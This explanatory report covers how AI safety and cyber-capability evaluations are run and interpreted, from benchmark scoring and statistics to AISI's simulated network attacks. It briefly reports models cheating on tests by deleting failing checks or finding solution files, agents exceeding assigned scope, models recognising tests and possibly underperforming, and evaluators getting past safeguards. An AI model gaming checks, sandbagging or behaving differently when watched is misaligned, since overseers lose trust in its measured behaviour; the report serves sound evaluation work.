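Of the benchmarks, 81% tested only known risks. This is partly unavoidable, since nobody can write a prompt for a failure they haven't imagined. Researchers can look for unexpected failures by using automated searches or letting several models interact, but few benchmarks use these methods. Most benchmarks also simplify the setting, with 143 relying on single exchanges and 186 using fixed data.

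About 79% of the benchmarks use a pass or fail rate as their main or only measure. Under that scoring, a rude joke and detailed help with a crime each count as one failure. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and just 14 of those justify the levels from earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. The other 22 rely on their makers' judgement or on labels from a language model, or give no reason.

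Even a graded scale can mislead people who assume that harm changes in proportion to the score. If a model's toxicity score roughly halves, from 0.48 to 0.23, users' exposure to harm may not have halved, because nobody has checked what a point on the scale corresponds to outside the test.

Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and ask readers to treat the exact counts as indicative, but the imbalance is large enough that it would remain even if some benchmarks were misclassified. The benchmarks still have uses. For example, a pass rate on known attacks can show whether an update has broken an existing safeguard.

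### Scoring the benchmarks themselves

Someone choosing between benchmarks also needs to know how each one could mislead. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduces BenchRisk, a score for this risk. The paper draws on 26 popular benchmarks to list 57 ways a benchmark can give its users faulty information, along with 196 mitigations.

Each failure mode gets a severity between 0 and 1 and starts with a likelihood of 1, as if it were certain to happen. Each countermeasure reduces the severity, the likelihood or both by a set fraction. Risk is severity times likelihood, and the benchmark earns points for the risk it removes.

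One failure mode is that developers can run the benchmark as often as they like. McGregor and colleagues gave this a severity of 0.8. AILuminate, a general safety benchmark, restricts such runs, which cuts the likelihood by 0.7. The remaining risk is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so AILuminate gets 0.8 − 0.24 = 0.56 points, while a benchmark without restrictions gets none.

They add up the points in five dimensions and convert them to a scale from 0 to 100, on which 100 means that a benchmark has countered every known failure:

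| Dimension | AILuminate | BBQ (social bias) | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longevity: will it stay informative? | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| Correctness: is the result unbiased? | 77 | 66 | 12 |
| Comprehensiveness: does it cover its subject? | 51 | 51 | 59 |
| Consistency: is the result stable? | 81 | 81 | 20 |
| Intelligibility: will users understand it? | 86 | 47 | 35 |

Longevity was the weakest dimension overall. Only two of the 26 benchmarks scored above 28 on it, mostly because academic researchers publish their test data so that others can reproduce the results. DualChem's makers withheld their questions so that models could not learn them in advance, but this makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. A funder could publish a sample of questions and keep the rest private for decisions about release.

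BenchRisk depends heavily on judgement. When five of the paper's authors separately scored BBQ, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 countermeasures, which is moderate agreement after allowing for chance. AILuminate, which has the highest average score, shares an author with BenchRisk. The project also plans to let benchmark makers score their own benchmarks without supplying evidence, on the grounds that they know their practices best, although they also have an incentive to score generously.

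BenchRisk also has a problem of construct validity. It records which precautions a benchmark's makers took, but nobody has yet shown that people who use high-scoring benchmarks make better decisions. McGregor and colleagues compared longevity scores with how quickly models improved on seven benchmarks, but considered seven too few for a conclusion. For now, BenchRisk is more useful as a checklist than as a ranking. A company choosing a benchmark can look up the failures that would matter most to its decision and see whether the makers did anything about them.

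### From a failure rate to failures in use

The number of failures in use depends on how often people send the kind of prompt that the test contains. Suppose two services each handle 10 million prompts a day with the same model, which fails 2% of a test (the figures are invented). The calculation for each service is:

*failures a day = prompts a day × share of the tested kind × failure rate*

Two services can have the same benchmark score while one has a hundred times as many failures, because it receives more prompts of the kind the benchmark tests. For example, two services might each receive 10 million prompts a day and fail on 2% of the tested kind. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is of that kind on the first service, it receives 10,000 of them a day and fails on 200. The second service, where the proportion is 1 in 100,000, receives 100 and fails on 2.

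The same adjustment can change the picture between kinds of harm. Yu and colleagues combined the refusal rates of an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, with the share of each kind of request in a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Per million prompts, their formula gives:

| Kind of request | Refusal rate | Requests | Requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 500 | 11 |
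| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 1,400 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 7,900 | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 59,300 | 9,014 |

The paper's results for violence and sexual content don't follow from its own inputs. With corrected arithmetic, refusal rates all lie between 80% and 98%, while the number of requests that get through differs by a factor of about 800.

These are counts of requests that the model did not refuse, so they have the same weakness as refusal rates. Some of the 11 replies about self-harm may have been what the person needed. The counts also ignore severity. A developer who worked only on the category with the highest count would focus on sexual content, even if a single bad reply about suicide did more damage than hundreds of explicit stories.

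Yu and colleagues include severity in their teenage benchmark. In scenarios involving a suicide attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the "good" standard 12.5% of the time. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because Yu and colleagues put ChatGPT's share of the relevant use at 59% and Claude's at 3%. A parent choosing a chatbot should look at the failure rates, which are equal, while a health authority deciding which company to call first should look at the burden.

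Failures can also be converted into an expected financial cost. For a medium-sized service with 3.6 million queries a year, Yu and colleagues assume that about 1% are attempts to get copyrighted text past the safeguards and that the model fails on 0.6% of these, which gives 216 failures. If 0.2% of those failures end in a lawsuit costing about $31,600, the expected cost is roughly $14,000 a year. The 1% actually covers attempts to get past safeguards on any subject, so the share seeking copyrighted text, and therefore the expected cost, could be much lower. The calculation is still useful because critics can see which number to dispute.

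All these calculations assume that a model fails as often in use as in the test, which often isn't true. Test writers tend to pick difficult prompts, which would make the estimate too high, while determined users rephrase and try again, which would make it too low. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports a study in which models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in use. Such a test can help a company choose between two models even when the failure rate it measures is a poor estimate of the rate in use.

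For cybercrime, the share of harmful prompts is very uncertain because criminals disguise their requests. An evaluator could report results for several assumed shares instead of one. If shares of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 lead to the same decision, the evaluator does not need to know which is right. The number of failures is also a poor measure of damage, since a criminal who gets one useful answer can use it against many victims.

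### Safety scores that follow general ability

A safety score can also rise without any work on safety. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety proposed a way to detect this. They collected many models' results on standard tests of abilities such as knowledge and reasoning. They then used a statistical method to find the single scale that best summarised the differences between models, and took each model's position on it as a measure of general ability. Finally, they calculated how closely the models' ranking on a safety benchmark matched their ranking in ability.

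A small invented example shows the idea:

| Model | General ability | Safety test X | Safety test Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 41 | 62 |
| 2 | 35 | 48 | 55 |
| 3 | 50 | 55 | 70 |
| 4 | 65 | 70 | 51 |
| 5 | 80 | 74 | 60 |
| Rank correlation with ability | | 1.0 | −0.3 |

A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. A developer could expect a better score on test X simply from training a larger model. Advertising that improvement as progress on safety would be what Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. Test Y may measure something that general ability does not supply, or it may only be noisy, and five models are too few to tell which.

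Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks rose strongly with a model's general ability, including scores for truthfulness, knowledge of ethics and how well people liked a model's answers. Scores for resisting attempts to get past safeguards, or for not flattering the user, were correlated more weakly, or even negatively, with ability. More capable models did worse on a test of hazardous knowledge because they knew more that could be misused. These results concern the models and benchmarks of 2024, so anyone relying on a current benchmark should recalculate these correlations with current models.

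Some safety properties improve with ability. A model that understands medicine better will give less dangerous advice, which benefits patients even if nobody was working on safety. A chatbot also needs considerable understanding to notice that a teenager's short story is about its author. Defining safety as whatever remains after removing the effect of ability would leave out much of what keeps people from harm.

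The correlation could also arise because the companies with the most capable models may spend the most on safety. The two scores would then rise together even if capability did nothing to improve safety. Transluce's finding that newer models handle obvious crises better is similarly ambiguous, since the improvement could come from safety training, greater general capability or both.

How much this matters depends on the decision. A company deciding whether to release a model should care about how it behaves, whatever the cause. A funder choosing which research to support needs to know whether the research caused the improvement, and can check whether a model does better than its ability would predict. In the invented table, a straight line through the five results on test X predicts a score of about 66 for a model with an ability of 65. If such a model scored 80 after being trained with a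 new safety method, the extra 14 points would be worth investigating. To find out whether the method caused them, the team would have to train the same model without it.

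## Running the test so that the result can be trusted

A model's score also depends on how evaluators run the test, and limiting how much the model can read and write can lead them to underrate it. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has six hacking tasks that it estimates would take a human expert eight hours or more. Its staff gave them to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (word fragments) per task, and the model solved five of the six on every attempt. When the staff removed the limit, it solved the sixth every time too, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

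Two bodies published advice on such choices in 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, a draft set of voluntary practices for setting the aim of a test, running it and reporting the result. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out what members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science agree on and what they still debate. The network is made up of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. In July it added a guide for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which builds on NIST's draft.

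### Choices that change the score

Evaluators first have to decide whether to measure the best a model can do or how it typically performs. A hospital choosing an assistant for its staff needs to know how the model typically performs under the conditions in which they will use it. For assessing the risk of cybercrime, the model's best performance matters more, because attackers will put effort into getting it. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for bringing out a model's full ability.

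The aim of a test determines what must stay the same across models. The International Network advises marking every model's answers in the same way. It accepts different prompts when the aim is to find each model's best performance, because a prompt that works well for one model may work poorly for another.

But searching for a good prompt can inflate the score. Suppose a model solves each of 30 tasks half the time, whatever the prompt. An evaluator who tries 20 prompts and reports the best result will report about 67% on average, purely by luck. The International Network counts tuning and reporting on the same data among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests using 2 to 5 tasks for first experiments, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning, and the other 20–30% for the final result. With 50 tasks, that might mean 3, 35 and 12 respectively. A single task would then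 move the final score by about 8 percentage points, so the suggested split is only a rule of thumb. An evaluator with thousands of tasks can keep a much larger share for the final result.

The harness is the software around the model, including its tools and the limits on their use. For its shorter hacking tasks, AISI uses a simple harness and the 2.5-million-token limit so that it can compare models over time, although both lower the scores. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can no longer calculate how long a task they can handle. Turning off internet access stops a model from looking up the answers, but it also removes a tool that a real attacker would have.

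Extra attempts can raise a score more than a new model does. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the safety document published with the model, reports that GPT-5.5 solved 66.7% of AISI's expert-level tasks in a single attempt, while its predecessor, GPT-5.4, solved 52.4%. When one success in five attempts was enough, the figures rose to 90.5% and 71.4%. The older model with five attempts therefore scored higher than the newer one with a single attempt, although the margins of error are wide. If GPT-5.5 had the same two-in-three chance on every task, it would be expected to solve about 99.6% of them within five attempts (1 − (1/3)⁵). The actual figure is lower because some tasks are much harder for it than others, and retrying helps little with the harder ones.

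The number of attempts to allow depends on the consequences of a failure. Allowing five attempts makes sense if an attacker could retry unnoticed, but only one if the first mistake would alert the defenders. Evaluators also need a rule for combining the results. A model that solves a task in two of five attempts would score 40% if the attempts are averaged, 100% if one success is enough, and 0% if most attempts must succeed.

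Evaluators can often set how long a model reasons before it answers, and more reasoning usually raises both the score and the cost. Companies that host the same model may also run it at lower numerical precision or limit input length, which is harder for evaluators to see. The model's answers can vary even on settings meant to remove randomness. The International Network therefore recommends comparing a few early results with published scores and investigating any large gap.

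Safeguards can make a model seem less capable than it is. A test with safeguards on measures what a user can get from the service today, while a test with them off measures what someone could get after finding a way past them. OpenAI gave AISI both a launch version of GPT-5.5 and one that refused less. AISI's experts took six hours to find a method that got past the cyber safeguards on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, so a low score with safeguards on would have been little evidence of what a determined attacker could do. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version.

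Evaluators can also mistake refusals for failures. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro, a model that anyone can download, sometimes refused the shorter hacking tasks, and that testers got past this by asking again. Counting the first refusal as a failure would have understated the model's skill.

Finally, evaluators choose who or what marks the answers. Software can check whether a model has found a code hidden in a target system, but a long written answer needs a person or an AI grader. If evaluators switch to a new AI grader between testing two models, they can't tell whether the model or the grader caused a change in the score. The International Network warns that automated marking tempts evaluators to test whatever a machine can score easily.

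### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI combines these choices in "The Last Ones", a test that simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring its surroundings to taking over the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to do this. A run counts as a full completion only if it gets through all 32 steps.

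AISI also records the average number of steps. The table combines AISI's figures with some collected in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Runs, by token limit | Average steps | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 at 10 million | 1.7 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 at 10 million, 5 at 100 million | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 at 10 million, 5 at 100 million | about 11 | 0 |
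| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 at 100 million | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 10 at 100 million | 22 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 at 100 million | 22 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 10 at 100 million | – | 6 |

The newer GLM-5.2, a downloadable model released in June 2026, got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, as AISI found.

Counting only full completions would score both GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6 at zero, although GPT-4o barely got started and Opus 4.6 got halfway. Average steps are a better early warning because they show progress long before any model finishes. But they can hide whether a model ever took over the network, which matters most to the company under attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the earlier version of Mythos Preview completed 3 of its 10 runs. Its average was 22 steps, so the other seven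 runs must have averaged about 18. A model that stopped at step 22 every time would have the same average without ever taking over the network.

The average is also a poor measure of skill, because each step depends on the one before and some are harder than others. One difficult step can stop a model that could have completed most of the later ones. An attack that stops early can still do harm, since a criminal might already have what he wants or might take over from the model himself.

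Checking the average number of steps against the number of complete runs can reveal reporting errors. Anterola and colleagues list an average of 22 steps beside 6 complete runs out of 10 for the later Mythos Preview. Ten runs at that average total 220 steps, and the six complete runs account for 192 of them, so the other four would have had to stop after about 7 steps each. That is unlikely for a model whose earlier version averaged about 18 in its incomplete runs. Anterola and colleagues probably combined the earlier version's average with the later version's completions.

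The sources also differ on how often GPT-5.5 completes the range. The April 2026 version of OpenAI's system card reports 1 completion in 10 attempts, Anterola and colleagues cite the same card for 2 in 10, and AISI reports 3 in 10. Extra runs, a different version of the model or a change in the scoring could each explain the difference. One success is enough to show that GPT-5.5 can complete the range, but ten attempts are too few to establish how often it does, since 2 in 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

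### What a bigger budget adds

The token limit has a large effect on these results. Anterola and colleagues cite a study of the range which found that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. They describe this as a higher chance of finishing the range, but no model had finished it when the study came out, so the figure presumably refers to steps completed.

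They also describe the relationship as log-linear, meaning each tenfold increase in tokens adds about the same number of steps. If a model averaged 10 steps with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million (invented figures), it would reach about 22 with a billion. According to AISI, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so a billion would cost around $850 at the same price, which a criminal gang could easily afford. Nobody knows whether the trend continues to a billion tokens, and a test that stops at 100 million can't show whether it does.

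Attackers can also make more attempts with a cheaper model. AISI estimates that the same run costs $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts for the price of one with Opus 4.6. The extra attempts would help a great deal with a step the model manages occasionally, but not with one it can never do. Giving every model 100 million tokens makes for a fair comparison, but an assessor interested in what criminals could do might do better to compare models at the same cost.

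### What a failed test shows

When a model fails a test, evaluators learn only that it didn't succeed with their set-up. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of the range and then stalled. AISI points out that evaluators can't tell from the record of its progress whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to plan and persist over a long task. The difference matters because a better harness or some human guidance might fix a planning problem within days.

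AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The earlier version of Mythos Preview failed to complete it because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the range. AISI therefore warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. The later version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

An assessor should therefore write that a model did not complete the range in ten runs of 100 million tokens with a particular harness, rather than that it can't carry out such an attack. The distinction matters because a company would want to quote the second claim when it releases the model.

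A model's failure at a task is still some evidence that others couldn't get it to succeed, and the evidence is stronger if the evaluators tried hard. Evaluators can raise the budget until the results stop improving, test a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and ask a second team to build its own harness. If they still can't get the model to do the task, a criminal with less time and skill probably can't either. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and says it probably underestimated them slightly.

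Success on the ranges is also limited evidence, because they have no active defenders or defensive tools and a model is not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. AISI could not say whether well-defended networks would withstand an attack. Adding defenders would make the test more realistic but the results harder to compare with earlier ones, so AISI would need to run some older models again.

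### Test data seen in training

Three problems can make a result misleading even when the evaluators have chosen their settings well. The first is contamination, which means that the model's training data included the test questions or very similar ones. The model may then recall an answer it couldn't have worked out. The International Network notes that training on a benchmark's format alone can raise the score.

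Evaluators can check for contamination by writing new questions of the same kind. Suppose a model gets 80% on a published test and 62% on the new questions. The model may have seen the published questions in training, or the new ones may be harder. The evaluators could compare the difficulty of the two sets by giving both to an older model whose training ended before the test was published. If that model gets 50% on each, the sets are about equally hard, and contamination is the more likely explanation.

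Keeping the questions private, as NIST does in its blind tests, prevents most of this. But the questions become less private each time someone sends them to a model on a developer's servers. Evaluators should find out whether the developer keeps the questions and what it may do with them.

### Cheating on the task

A model can also get a high score without doing the task. The International Network lists examples such as searching the internet for the answers, deleting a software check that the model's code keeps failing, and finding a solution file left in the test environment. Such a score overstates the model's ability at the intended task, though it may reveal something about its tendency to cheat.

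Reading a sample of transcripts by hand often isn't enough to find cheating, because cheating may be rare. If it happens in 1% of runs, someone who reads 50 randomly chosen transcripts has a 61% chance of seeing none. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes an AI tool that staff at CAISI, the US government's testing centre, built to search transcripts of the centre's past tests for cheating. CAISI encourages evaluators to say how they reviewed their transcripts, so that readers can tell whether a report of no cheating followed a thorough search.

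Cheating is particularly hard to define in a hacking test, where finding an unintended route is part of the skill. A model that takes over the simulated network through a flaw the network's designers overlooked has arguably shown the ability they wanted to measure, but one that finds the answer in a forgotten file on the test server has not. Evaluators should write down the permitted routes in advance and check whether the model keeps to them. OpenAI has disclosed that agents sometimes went beyond their assigned scope in a test that AISI began in July 2026.

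Evaluators also have to decide how to count runs in which they find cheating. If a model succeeds honestly in 60 of 100 runs, cheats in 10 and fails in 30, its score is 60% if they count the cheating runs as failures, 67% if they exclude them and 70% if they count them as successes.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is the hardest of the three problems to correct for. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the share of responses that mentioned being in a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. In Apollo's tests of the more recent GPT-5.5, 22.1% of samples contained clear signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment, according to OpenAI's system card. The rates for early versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex were 17.3% and 11.7%. These three figures are comparable with one another, but not necessarily with the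 2025 ones, which may come from different tests.

One of Apollo's results for GPT-5.5 shows why this matters. Apollo gave the model a reason to underperform, and it scored 99.6% anyway. However, the model remarked on the test in 52% of those samples and in none of the samples without such a reason. We can't tell from the score alone whether the model has no tendency to underperform or whether it recognised what Apollo was looking for.

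Evaluators can estimate how much a model's awareness of being tested might affect the result. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model misbehaves in 20 of 1,000 runs, or 2%. In 221 other runs, it remarks on the test and does not misbehave. Among the 779 runs without a remark, the rate of misbehaviour is 2.6%. But the International Network cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. If that happened in half of the 779 runs, and the model did not misbehave in those either, the rate in the remaining runs would be about 5%. If the assessor's decision would be the same at 2% and at 5%, the assessor can proceed. Otherwise, the assessor needs a test with more realistic tasks, or evidence from actual use.

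Discarding the runs with remarks doesn't solve the problem, because those runs are likely to come from the most artificial tasks, which may also give a model the most opportunity to misbehave. A fall in the number of remarks isn't necessarily progress either, since a developer could train a model to stop making them even though it still recognises tests.

### What a test report should contain

The International Network's members agree that other people should, in principle, be able to repeat a test. Drawing on the network's guide and CAISI's advice on cheating, a report would need to include:

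- the question behind the test, and whether it concerns a model's best or typical performance
- the exact version of the model, and which company hosted it
- the tasks, the version of the test software, and which tasks the evaluators used for tuning
- the prompts, tools, reasoning setting, token limit and number of attempts
- which safeguards were on, and any methods the evaluators used to get past them
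- the marking rules, the grader, and how often the grader agreed with people
- the settings the evaluators tried and dropped, with their reasons
- the results with their uncertainty, including any cheating, how the evaluators looked for it, and how often the model remarked on the test

The evaluators should also keep complete transcripts of the model's and grader's work, and label each run as a trial, a tuning run or part of the final result. Without those labels, someone could later count a trial run as a failure or leave out an inconvenient run. Such records would probably explain why GPT-5.5 has three different completion counts.

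Publishing a full account of how evaluators got a model to carry out an attack would help others do the same. The network's members have not agreed on what to share or how flexible a standard report template should be. Evaluators could publish the settings and results, and give the transcripts and attack methods to a second evaluator who can repeat the test confidentially.

Even a perfect record of a test may not be enough to repeat it if the model is no longer available. Developers update and withdraw the models they host, and the two versions of Mythos Preview shared a name but had very different results. A model with downloadable weights stays the same as long as someone keeps a copy, so anyone can repeat a test of it years later. For other models, the developer would have to keep the tested version and let a second evaluator use it.

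## Working out how certain a result is

A test only estimates a model's true success rate, which is the share of successes evaluators would see if they could repeat the test without limit. A confidence interval is the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well.

### What ten runs can show

Evaluators can use the Clopper-Pearson method to calculate an exact interval from a count of successes. With 2 successes in 10 runs, the lower end of the 95% interval is the true success rate at which 2 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which 2 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. This interval runs from about 3% to 56%. For 6 successes in 10 runs, it runs from about 26% to 88%.

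The 95% means that an evaluator who always calculates intervals this way will capture the true rate at least 95% of the time. More runs narrow the interval, but halving its width takes about four times as many. The interval is about 13% to 29% for 20 successes in 100 runs, and 18% to 23% for 200 in 1,000.

Checking whether two models' intervals overlap is too strict a test of whether the models differ, though people often use it. If one model completes 2 of 10 runs and another completes 8, their intervals (3% to 56% and 44% to 97%) overlap, yet two equally good models would show a gap at least this large only about 2% of the time. If the second model completes 6 runs instead, equally good models would show a gap at least that large about 17% of the time, so the second model may not be better.

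### When no failures appear

Safety tests often look for rare failures, and the best possible result is none at all. Suppose a model handles 300 harmful requests without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean trials in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At 95% confidence, a failure rate of up to about 1% therefore remains possible. Beyond a few dozen trials, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean trials:

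| Clean trials | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

A limit of one in a million is reasonable for a large service, which could still fail ten times a day if it received 10 million requests of the tested kind daily. But few evaluators can afford 3 million trials of a long task. At $85 a run, the cost of Claude Opus 4.6 on the simulated company network, 300 runs would cost $25,500 and 3 million would cost $255 million.

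A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%. If the developer then fixed the fault, the evaluators would have to start counting again, since the earlier trials tested a different system.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reached a similar number in a note on its own method. To find the length of task that a model completes 99% of the time, METR would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. The tasks would also have to be almost free of mistakes. If 2% were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and METR would conclude that no model reaches 99% at any length.

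### Repeated trials and determined attackers

These calculations assume that the trials are independent, meaning that if you know the model's overall rate, the result of one trial doesn't help you predict the next. Repeated runs of the same task usually violate this assumption. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

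If a tester sends each of 30 prompts ten times, the 300 clean trials may therefore provide little more evidence than 30 would. The limit would then be close to 10%, not 1%. Rewording the same prompt ten ways has a similar problem, because a model that refuses one version will probably refuse most of the others.

*Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026), a guide from the job-search company Indeed, recommends a method that accounts for repeated runs of the same prompt. A computer draws a new set of prompts at random from the original ones, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and includes all the runs of each prompt it draws. It recalculates the score, repeats the process many times, and takes the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. This doesn't work when there are no failures, because every new set would also have none and the interval would have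 no width. In that case, the tester can use the table above with the number of distinct prompts.

Attackers create a bigger problem, because they don't choose their prompts at random. Suppose an odd phrasing always defeats a model's safeguards, but only one ordinary request in 10 million contains it. A tester who sends 3 million ordinary requests has about a 74% chance of never seeing it. An attacker who finds the phrasing can use it every time and pass it on to others. This is another reason to record how much effort it takes to break a model, as CAISI does in its hijacking tests.

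### The questions in the test and others like them

A score may describe only the questions in a test, or it may support a claim about similar questions too. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the similar questions the test could have contained.

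Suppose evaluators ask a model 100 questions ten times each, and it always gets the same 60 right and the other 40 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is 60% with almost no uncertainty, since another round would give the same result. But if the 100 questions were drawn at random from a larger pool, the 95% interval for its generalized accuracy is about 50% to 70%.

Now suppose a second model always gets the same 66 questions right, including 16 that the first model gets wrong, while the first gets 10 right that the second gets wrong. The second model is better on these 100 questions, but its advantage on the larger pool could be anywhere from −4 to +16 percentage points, so the first model might be better there.

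NIST's *New Report* compares models' results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual formula for the standard error, which divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions, gave valid confidence intervals for generalized accuracy but overly wide ones for benchmark accuracy.

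Keller and colleagues propose a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that is common in other fields but rare in AI testing. It assigns each AI model an ability and each question a difficulty, and uses the two to estimate the chance of a correct answer. It treats the difficulties as random draws from a wider population, so evaluators can estimate how much the score would change with other questions. On data from 22 AI models and three benchmarks, its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simple averaging, but with narrower intervals. The method requires more assumptions about the data than averaging does, though evaluators can check some of them.

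The method also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. This helps evaluators decide whether to add questions or repeat the ones they have. For a simple average, the calculation is:

*variance of the score = B/n + W/(n × k)*

*B* is the variation between questions, *W* is the inconsistency on a single question, *n* is the number of questions and *k* is the number of runs of each. Suppose a model averages 60%, with *B* = 0.16 and *W* = 0.08:

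| Questions | Runs of each | Total runs | Margin of error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | ±9.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | ±8.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | ±7.9 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | ±4.8 |

Adding 300 questions helps far more here than adding 9,900 repeats, but the balance differs between tests. NIST reports that a group of models averaged about 83% on both a set of questions about reading tables and a set about whether arguments are logically valid. The models' results varied more from question to question on the table set. They were less consistent on the logic set when they answered the same question again, so repeats would help more with that set.

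Extra questions reduce the error only if they come from the population the score is meant to cover. A test-writer who knows only chemistry could add a thousand chemistry questions and get a very precise score that is a poor measure of physics ability. In practice, hardly anyone draws test questions at random from a defined pool, so even an interval for generalized accuracy depends on which questions its users count as similar to those on the test.

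The 32-step simulated attack is an extreme case because all its runs use the same network. More runs would give a more precise estimate of how often a model takes over that network, but wouldn't show how it would do on others. Anterola and colleagues therefore treat the results as a proxy for ability rather than a direct estimate of success in real cybercrime. An evaluator who already has ten runs would probably learn more from testing a new kind of network than from another hundred runs on the same one.

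### How METR measures a time horizon

These problems combine in a well-known measure, METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the time people typically take on tasks that a model succeeds at in half of its attempts. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, so a model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily work alone for two hours. It usually finishes the tasks it can do much faster than a person would.

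METR starts by paying skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. If several people complete a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average. For times of 2 and 8 hours, the geometric mean is 4 hours, while the ordinary average is 5. If a task has no usable timing, researchers estimate how long it would take.

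The model then attempts each task several times, and METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the curve it fits to the results, which can be written as:

*chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)*

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. METR chooses the *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and failures most likely. With *h* = 12 hours and *β* = 0.6, which come close to METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, the curve predicts:

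| Time the task takes a person | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour 11 minutes | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 121 hours | 20% |

The last row is pure extrapolation, because none of METR's tasks is longer than 30 hours.

METR calculates the interval with a version of the resampling method described above. Its roughly 230 tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks, so the computer draws families first, then tasks within them, then attempts at those tasks. METR also gives tasks in large families less weight, so that a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

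In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. It had by then enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours. The upper end of the interval was 2.3 times the estimate, compared with 4.4 times using the old set.

### How the choice of tasks moves the result

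Even the enlarged set has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had human timings for 5 of them. The most capable models complete most of the shorter tasks, so their horizons depend heavily on these few long ones. METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Changing the tasks also changed the estimates for the same models. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. As a result, the estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

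A few tasks can have a large effect on a single model's result. When METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all of the drop came from a few AI research tasks on which the model did very well, apparently because it is good at that kind of work rather than because it had seen the answers in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

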